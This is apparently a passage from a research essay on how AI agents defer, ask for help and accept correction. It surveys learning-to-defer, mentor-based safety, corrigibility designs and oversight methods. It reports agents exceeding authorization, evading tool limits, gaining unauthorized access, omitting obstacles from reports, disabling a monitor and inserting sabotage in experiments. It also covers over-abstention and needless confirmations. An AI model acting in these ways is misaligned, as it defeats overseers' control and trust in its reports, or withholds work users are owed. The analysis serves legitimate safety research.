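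Wilcox and his co-authors count every abstention as false if the correct answer is on the list. But a model that doesn't know the finding has a good reason to abstain whether or not the correct answer is listed. Astra's results suggest that it chose fairly well which questions to answer. Its abstention rates and overall score imply that, when the correct answer was listed, about nine in ten of its answers were right. When the correct answer was missing, it still picked a wrong option 26% of the time.

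Some agents can gather more evidence before deciding whether to answer or abstain. *EarthRecord* (2026) gave agents questions about changes in land use and tools for examining satellite images. In 36 runs where the evidence couldn't settle the question, ten models reported this at least 30 times, while Gemini 3 Flash did so 5 times. Some models also gave up on questions that had an answer. On questions about recognizing land features, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of runs, usually without opening an image, and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 4%. An agent that can easily reduce its uncertainty should try that before it abstains or interrupts a person.

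Many of these models abstain far more readily than those in AbstentionBench, but the tests aren't directly comparable because both 2026 tests explicitly offered abstention as an answer. Moon's experiment shows how much that option alone can affect whether models abstain.

### Training a model to hand over

Abstaining leaves the user without an answer, so it's often better to pass the question to an expert. The model then needs a rule for identifying questions the expert is more likely to get right. Mozannar and Sontag train this rule together with the classifier, using examples that record both the correct label and the expert's decision.

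Their network has one output for each label and an extra one for "defer". Write q for the softmax of the scores. For an input with correct label y, on which the expert chose m, the training loss is

$$-\ln q_y \;-\; \mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\ln q_{\text{defer}}$$

The first term is the usual classifier loss. The second applies only when the expert was right, and it pushes the network toward deferring on similar inputs.

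To see what the network learns, let η_k be the probability that label k is correct and e the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is smallest when

$$q_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+e}, \qquad q_{\text{defer}} = \frac{e}{1+e}$$

The "defer" output is therefore largest exactly when e is greater than every η_k. In the earlier X-ray example, with 80% for pneumonia and 85% for the radiologist, the outputs are 43% for pneumonia and 46% for deferring. With enough data and a flexible enough network, minimizing this loss leads to the best possible division of labor. Mozannar and Sontag call a loss with this property "consistent".

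Developers can also add a penalty for using the expert's time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) describes a version in which the loss for deferring is a fixed penalty plus the expert's error. If the fixed penalty is 0.1 and the loss for a mistake is 1, the network should label this X-ray itself, because the expert's 0.85 chance of being right, minus 0.1, is less than the network's 0.80.

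This method learns the handover rule from outcomes, so nobody has to choose a confidence threshold by hand. But it relies on the training cases resembling the cases in use. If the hospital buys a new scanner, or the radiologist retires, the network's estimate of how it compares with the expert may be out of date. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses the change of expert.

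The method also needs correct labels that don't just repeat the expert's opinion. If the question is what a person wants, and her answer is correct by definition, e is always 1. The network should then defer every time, as in the off-switch game with a perfectly rational human, unless asking is penalized.

### Asking a mentor in unfamiliar states

Ordinary learning methods assume that an agent can recover from any single mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), by Plaut and colleagues, drops that assumption. It uses "catastrophe" to mean any irreparable harm, and observes that an agent that learns by trying everything will eventually try something catastrophic.

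In their model, the agent meets a new state at every step and either acts or asks a mentor what she would do. The chance that action a avoids catastrophe in state s is μ(s, a). The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these chances over all steps, so small risks add up. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

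Without further assumptions, Plaut and his co-authors prove, the agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Their positive result needs two assumptions. One is that the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn if mistakes were harmless. The other is that her advice carries over to similar states. If m(s) is the mentor's action in state s, then for some constant L,

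$$\bigl|\mu(s, m(s)) - \mu(s, m(s'))\bigr| \le L\,\lVert s - s'\rVert$$

In words, copying what she did in a nearby state is almost as safe as doing what she would do here.

The agent learns a policy from a mentor's answers. Before it acts, it checks whether the mentor has taken the proposed action in a state close to the current one. If she hasn't, it asks her for help. As the number of steps grows, the share of steps on which it asks and its extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor's both fall toward zero.

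For example, suppose L is 0.01 and the agent asks the mentor for help whenever the nearest suitable example is more than 0.001 away. Each step it takes alone adds at most 0.00001 to the risk, so 1,000 such steps add at most about 1 percentage point. This is on top of the mentor's own risk, because the guarantee compares the agent with her.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning a high reward in settings where some actions can't be undone. The mentor doesn't have to be optimal. Because the agent relies on similar states, the bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. As a rough illustration, if each feature of a state runs from 0 to 1 and the agent needs an example in every interval of 0.1, two features require 100 examples and ten features require 10 billion. The paper notes that earlier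 work by Kosoy (2019) needs no measure of similarity, but assumes that the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one.

These guarantees are attractive here because the agent asks when a state is far from its examples, however confident it is. It will therefore still ask when it is wrongly certain about an unfamiliar state. But, as with distance-based out-of-distribution detectors, the distance measure has to capture whatever makes a state dangerous. If it leaves out a feature that the mentor's choices depend on, there may be no value of L that makes the second assumption true. Even if states where this matters are normally rare, a planner that searches for attractive actions could reach them often.

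### What do deployed agents do?

Public evidence on deployed agents tends to cover whether they overstep their limits, which is related to but different from how often they stop to ask. OpenAI built a test of this kind after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model exceeds its authorization. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra's score could come from asking for help, giving up or finding a permitted solution, so it doesn't show how often the model asked.

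Asking too often is also a fault. In its safety tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI included "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviors. Training an agent not to ask needless questions may also suppress necessary ones, so developers need to count the necessary questions it fails to ask.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where its model Claude should have stopped. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It also got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

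In most of the cases, Claude couldn't finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. According to a summary by the Korean PyTorch community (2026), Anthropic calls this "persistence" and thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures.

An earlier report, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers four more serious cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believed this description would have been wrong about the consequences of its actions, but the error would have come from its instructions rather than from search or from training that favored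 confidence.

Agents can also fail to say that something went wrong. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The system card calls these "known obstacles" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced the omissions. A person who isn't told about an obstacle can't decide what to do about it, even if the agent would have followed her decision.

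Neither Anthropic's October report nor OpenAI's announcement shows that miscalibration caused the behavior. A model that gets around a fee may be wrongly sure that its user would approve, may doubt this and go ahead anyway, or may never consider the question. Only the first case is overconfidence. If a model knows about an obstacle but doesn't mention it, the immediate fault is in its reporting.

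To separate these explanations, researchers could have an agent estimate, before each risky step, the chance that its user would approve, and then ask the user. If users approved only 60% of the steps the agent rated at 95%, the agent would be overconfident. If it took steps it had rated at 30%, and users approved about 30% of them, its estimates would be accurate and the failure would lie in how it acted on them.

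## Which designs accept correction without calibrated uncertainty?

Carey's hard-coded shutdown module would make an agent obey no matter how sure it was of its plan, as long as the agent had no reason to avoid the module. Other designs also rely less on the agent's confidence and more on a mentor, a ranking of goals, a prediction or a record of past harm. Search and training can corrupt some of these too.

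### Planning for the worst plausible case

Suppose a robot has three models of the world that fit its experience. Plan A would be worth 10 under the first model, 9 under the second and −50 under the third. Plan B would be worth 4, 5 and 3. If the robot gives the third model a probability of 1% and splits the rest equally, A has an expected value of 8.9 and B of 4.5, so an ordinary maximizer picks A. A worst-case agent compares the lowest value of each plan, −50 and 3, and picks B. It would do the same if it gave the third model a probability of 0.01%, as long as it still counted that model as plausible. Its choice depends on which models it considers, not on their exact probabilities. A robot that had left out the third model would pick A by either method.

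*Pessimism about Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposed an agent that plans for pessimistic world models and sometimes hands control to a mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) gets similar caution from a simpler construction. Its agent maximizes expected reward and has a prior that covers every environment a computer program could simulate, so the prior includes the true environment if the world is computable. Actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but the prior also allows a reward of −L, for some large L.

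After a long run of normal rewards, the agent expects familiar actions to keep paying well. It can't be so sure about new ones. Its prior includes programs that pay normal rewards until some event first happens, and then pay −L forever. Until the event happens, such a program can predict everything the agent sees as well as the true model does, so experience can't rule it out. If p is the probability that the agent gives to this permanent penalty, its best plan is worth at most

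$$1-(L+1)\,p$$

Whenever its best plan is worth −1 or less, the agent lets a mentor, either a human operator or a trusted AI, choose the next action. If the penalty L is 999, a 0.2% chance of incurring it is enough to cause a handover. The agent's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this to work, but in unfamiliar situations they have to stay above a floor.

The agent also follows a randomly chosen mentor from time to time, less and less often. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does about as well as the best mentor, or better, on all but a vanishing share of steps. Their safety result concerns any event E that a program can recognize from the record of actions and observations. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest such program, and C a constant. The agent's own planning will never trigger E before a mentor has done so if

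$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

This protection is expensive. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the L that the theorem requires. It also doubles the limit on how often the agent may need to hand over for safety, which is

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

where γ is the agent's discount factor and w is the prior probability of the true environment. For L = 999, γ = 0.99 and a world that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 69 million steps. The actual number may be much lower. But a program that recognized harm in the everyday sense would be very long, so L would have to be astronomically large.

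In the theorem, search can't exploit a gap in the test for novelty, because the prior includes every test that a program could run. No real system can compute this prior. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks might approximate it, and say experiments are needed to show whether the balance between safety and performance is practical. A learned approximation would miss some kinds of novelty. A planner would then favor high-reward plans that it wrongly treated as familiar, which is also how search defeats an uncertainty penalty.

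The mentors have to be safe even in situations that the agent created and that they would never have entered themselves. The design also blocks beneficial new actions as readily as harmful ones, and the agent might build a successor without these restrictions, which a mentor may be unable to stop. The agent also doesn't respond to orders as such. If L is large enough, the first stop order it observes will cause a handover because it is new, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a handover once such orders become routine.

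### Ranking deference above the task

An agent can also defer because its utility function rewards deference directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the utility is a weighted sum of five terms:

$$U = \alpha_1U_1+\alpha_2U_2+\alpha_3U_3+\alpha_4U_4+\alpha_5U_5$$

In order of weight, they reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding side effects and doing the task. Waiting scores 1, while acting alone or switching itself off scores −1. The other safety terms also lie between −1 and 1, and the task term lies between −B and B. The agent always waits if

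$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3+\alpha_4+2B\alpha_5$$

The left side is what the agent gains by waiting, and the right side is the most it could lose on truthfulness, side effects and the task by doing so. If B is 10 and the weights are 100, 50, 40, 30 and 1, the agent gains 200 by waiting and loses at most 130. The agent's confidence in its plan doesn't affect this comparison.

By Theorem 1, with suitable weights, every optimal policy in a one-round off-switch game waits, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes side effects. Within those constraints, it does the task as well as possible. This holds regardless of what the human and the agent know or how often the human errs.

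The theorem concerns the true terms, but developers would have to learn at least some of them from data. The paper's abstract describes the learning error as a mean squared error, whereas its theorems require the learned utility to be close to the true one on every possible history. The difference matters a great deal when an agent searches for the highest-scoring history. With the weights above, true scores range from −230 to 150. Suppose the learned utility is exact except on one history in a million, in which the agent acts without approval and the learned score is 400 points too high. The mean squared error is only 0.16, but the agent ranks this history above all others and will bring it about if it can.

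If every error is small, the one-round guarantee weakens gradually. With these weights and a perfect planner, the chance of a violation is at most about 6% when no error exceeds 0.1 points.

Over many rounds, the limit is divided by the discount factor, γ, once more each round. According to the proof, its conditions can be met for γ below one third at best, or for higher values if designers cap the rewards. But this leaves out that raising the fourth weight also forces the first three up. With that included, γ has to be below one tenth without a cap, so the limit loosens more than tenfold with each round. The many-round guarantee that people benefit is weaker still. It requires the task to be worth at least its maximum, B, in every situation without a violation, and even then it tolerates no error.

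The five terms are added together, so a large enough error in a low-ranked term can outweigh a high-ranked one. Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a strict ranking for shutdown. Their robot first compares options by whether they comply with the person's instruction to shut down or stay on, and considers the task only to break ties.

A finite bonus for compliance wouldn't guarantee it. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 10, a robot that can finish eleven more tasks by ignoring an order gains 110 and loses only 100. An infinite bonus would make all obedient options equally good, so the robot couldn't choose between them. Preferences that rank compliance strictly above tasks are called non-Archimedean, because no number of completed tasks is worth as much as one act of compliance.

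Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to build in this ranking, because robots may learn it badly from examples. If the examples don't record whether the person had ordered a shutdown, the robot learns to prefer shutting down or staying on, whichever was more common.

A strict ranking is very sensitive to errors at the top. The paper notes that a top-ranked rule against killing might forbid a robot from driving, since every trip carries some risk of killing someone. It argues that a shutdown order is clearer and easier to model, and assumes that human error affects only judgments about the task. But if the robot has to estimate its chance of complying, a tiny error in that estimate outweighs any amount of task value, and a search will favor plans that benefit from the error. The model also takes the order as given, so it doesn't cover a robot that discourages people from giving one.

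### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

The *Corrigibility Transformation* can start from almost any goal. Designers first give the agent a way to refuse updates, including shutdown, without giving anything up, so that it gains nothing from preventing them in ways that require a sacrifice. They then reward each action before it takes effect. The reward is the predicted value, under the original goal, of taking that action and refusing any update, plus a small bonus δ if the agent actually accepts updates. They train the agent to care only about this immediate reward.

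Suppose a robot is heading for a target worth 100 points. It must cross a tile that sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time. It can disable the tile by pressing a button, but the delay loses it 5 points.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 100 | 100 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 10 | 101 |
| Press the button, refuse shutdown | 95 | 95 |
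| Press the button, accept shutdown | 95 | 96 |

The transformed robot goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if the signal comes. The paper proves that a transformed agent has no incentive to protect its goal from updates sent through the designated channel. The agent also performs as well as the original until someone requests an update. The proof assumes the original goal places no value on its own survival, and the performance claim also assumes the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal.

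The design depends on the predicted value of refusing, but an error in that prediction can't make the agent refuse, because accepting always earns δ more for any given action. The error can still lead the agent to block updates in another way. If the prediction overrates pressing the button by 6 points, pressing it and accepting shutdown scores 102, so the robot disables the tile. A search through many actions is likely to find errors like this one.

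The agent may also block updates without having made any error, if doing so doesn't make it worse off or is useful for another reason. According to the paper, disrupting the channel must therefore leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Carey's scheme for compensating robots that shut down depended on the same condition.

In one of the paper's experiments, researchers trained simulated robots in a similar grid, with 64 training runs for each design. Transformed robots accepted shutdown in 89% of runs, close to the 90% of cases in which a signal would come, while ordinary robots did so in 6%. Robots that couldn't refuse shutdown pressed the disabling button in 63% of runs, the failure Carey predicted for hard-coded obedience.

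In another experiment, three language models were told to cheat on impossible coding tests while a monitor watched their reasoning. They disabled the monitor 73% of the time with the original goal and 1% with the transformed one. But the prompt for the transformed goal told them to act as though they would disable the monitor, "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result is mainly evidence that they follow instructions.

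According to the paper, an agent can still do serious damage before anyone sends an update, or block one as an unintended side effect. For the design to cover other agents that this agent might build, designers need to know which actions create agents that resist correction. The transformed agent also accepts updates from whoever controls the channel, even if those updates replace a beneficial goal with one that serves private interests.

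### Letting people decline to rank

Incomplete preferences add to the robot's uncertainty instead of replacing it. Suppose Harriet cares about quiet and location. Hotel A scores 9 for quiet and 3 for location, and hotel B scores 4 and 8. If she weights quiet by w and location by 1 − w, A's total is higher than B's by 10w − 5. She has no fixed weight, so w varies around 0.5 each time she has to choose, and she picks each hotel about half the time. But she always prefers hotel C, which scores 5 and 9, to B, because C is better on both.

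Forcing a human to choose between options she can't rank makes her look error-prone to the robot, so Benavoli and colleagues let her say that she can't rank them. The robot then learns two utility functions and treats an option as better only if it scores higher on both. They prove that, by this standard, neither acting at once nor doing nothing is ever better than deferring to a rational human. They also expect a robot to defer more often when it must learn several utility functions, because it will be less certain of them.

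This doesn't help if Harriet makes real mistakes and the robot is certain of both functions. Deferring is then always dominated, just as it was never optimal with a single function. Even when deferring isn't dominated, the theory may leave the robot undecided between options, so designers need to add a rule that it should then ask her.

The robot also needs a utility function for everything Harriet cares about. If it has none for safety, a dangerous hotel can score best on both quiet and location. A large enough search can also find a plan that the robot overrates on every function.

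### Setting caution from observed harm

Designers can also adjust an agent's caution according to how much harm its actions turn out to do. In a method proposed by Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, an agent proposes several actions, including a safe baseline such as doing nothing. Several overseers, which may be weaker AI models, score each action. A program then picks the action with the highest

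$$U(a)-\lambda\sum_i\bigl|q_i(a)-q_i(a_0)\bigr|$$

where U is the agent's own score, qᵢ is overseer i's score and a₀ is the baseline. This penalty doesn't measure disagreement among the overseers. If five of them each score an action 3 points below the baseline, they agree completely, but the sum is 15.

After each action, the program observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the average loss the designers will tolerate and η scales each adjustment.

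The guarantee follows in a few steps. Let λ̄ be the level from which the program always picks the baseline. The baseline causes no loss, so λ falls whenever it reaches that level and can never exceed λ̄ + η. If we add up the adjustments over T steps, the total loss minus αT equals the overall change in λ divided by η. If λ starts at λ₀, it follows that

$$\text{average loss} \le \alpha+\frac{\bar\lambda-\lambda_0+\eta}{\eta\,T}$$

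The theorem doesn't require anyone's confidence to be calibrated, and it holds even if an adversary picks the situations. It does require the overseers to tell harmful actions from the baseline. Suppose the agent scores a harmful action 1 point above the baseline, and the overseers' scores for the two actions differ by a total of 0.1. Then λ must reach 10 to exclude the harmful action. If λ starts at 0, η is 0.1 and the target is 5%, the bound is about 15% after 1,000 steps and 6% after 10,000. If the total difference is only 0.001, the bound stays above 100% for the first 10,000 steps. If the overseers give both actions the same scores, no λ excludes the harmful one and the theorem doesn't apply. Training an agent against the overseers would favor such actions.

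The measured loss has to be accurate too. If the developers notice only half the harm, keeping the measured rate at 5% allows a true rate of 10%. Each violation they miss also lowers λ, which gives the agent more freedom. Overman and Bayati extend the guarantee to delayed reports and to random errors that average out, but the errors become systematic if the agent learns to hide harm.

The guarantee covers only the average, so at a 5% target, about 50 harmful steps in a row can follow 1,000 harmless ones. In the basic algorithm, λ can fall below zero, which would reward actions for differing from the baseline. The paper's coding experiment avoided this by keeping λ at zero or above. Overman and Bayati consider the method less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes.

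In that experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each of 300 real software issues, using different amounts of effort. Half the time, the researchers secretly told it to put a vulnerability in the most thorough patch. Ten calls to a smaller model served as overseers, and the least thorough patch was the baseline.

| Selection rule | Sabotaged patches chosen | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
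| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept sabotage near or below its targets, but at the 5% target it gained only 2.3 of the 17 points available over the baseline. The researchers also knew which patches were sabotaged, so the program got the correct loss after every choice. In practice, developers may not find a vulnerability for months, if at all.

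### The case for keeping uncertainty

An agent with a fixed rule of obedience can't tell a good order from a bad one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes an example where the proposed action is worth −2, shutting down is worth −1 and a careless human approves everything. The corrigible agent waits for approval, gets it and takes the action, even though shutting down would do less harm. A robot in the original off-switch game that knew these values would have switched itself off. A fixed rule would also make the self-driving car in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example let its toddler passenger stop it in traffic.

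Uncertainty also helps an agent decide when to ask, whereas the agent with five utility terms waits for approval every time. Suppose a household robot makes 1,000 choices a day and is unsure about 20 of them. Each question lowers its owner's utility by 1, and an answer raises it by 8 if the robot was unsure and by nothing otherwise. Asking only when unsure raises her utility by 140 a day, while asking every time lowers it by 840. This advantage depends on the robot being unsure about the right 20 choices.

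The same judgment that lets a robot reject a bad order can lead it to reject a good one if its model is wrong. Wrongly obeying a shutdown order usually leaves a task unfinished, while wrongly ignoring one can do irreversible harm. A fixed rule to obey is therefore easiest to defend for shutdown, when stopping is safe. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aircraft's autopilot, which is safe to switch off if a qualified pilot can take over. The rule is harder to defend for orders to act, because obeying a bad one may itself do the harm.

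Their layered robot ranks shutdown first and uses uncertainty for everything else. If it is overconfident about a task, it may still act without asking, but people can shut it down if they notice in time and it recognizes their order.

| Design | What must be right | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case planning with a mentor | The test for novelty, and the mentors | No exact version is computable, and it blocks good new actions too |
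| Weighted terms with deference first | The learned utility on every history the agent can reach | One large error can outweigh the safety terms |
| Strict priority for shutdown | Recognition of the order | Tiny errors at the top outweigh any task |
| Corrigibility transformation | The predicted value of each action, and a cost for blocking updates | The agent may block updates if that is free or overrated |
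| Incomplete preferences | The list of things people care about, and the robot's uncertainty | A certain robot still won't defer to a fallible person |
| Caution set from observed harm | The measured loss, the baseline and the overseers | Hidden harm lowers caution, and the average allows rare disasters |
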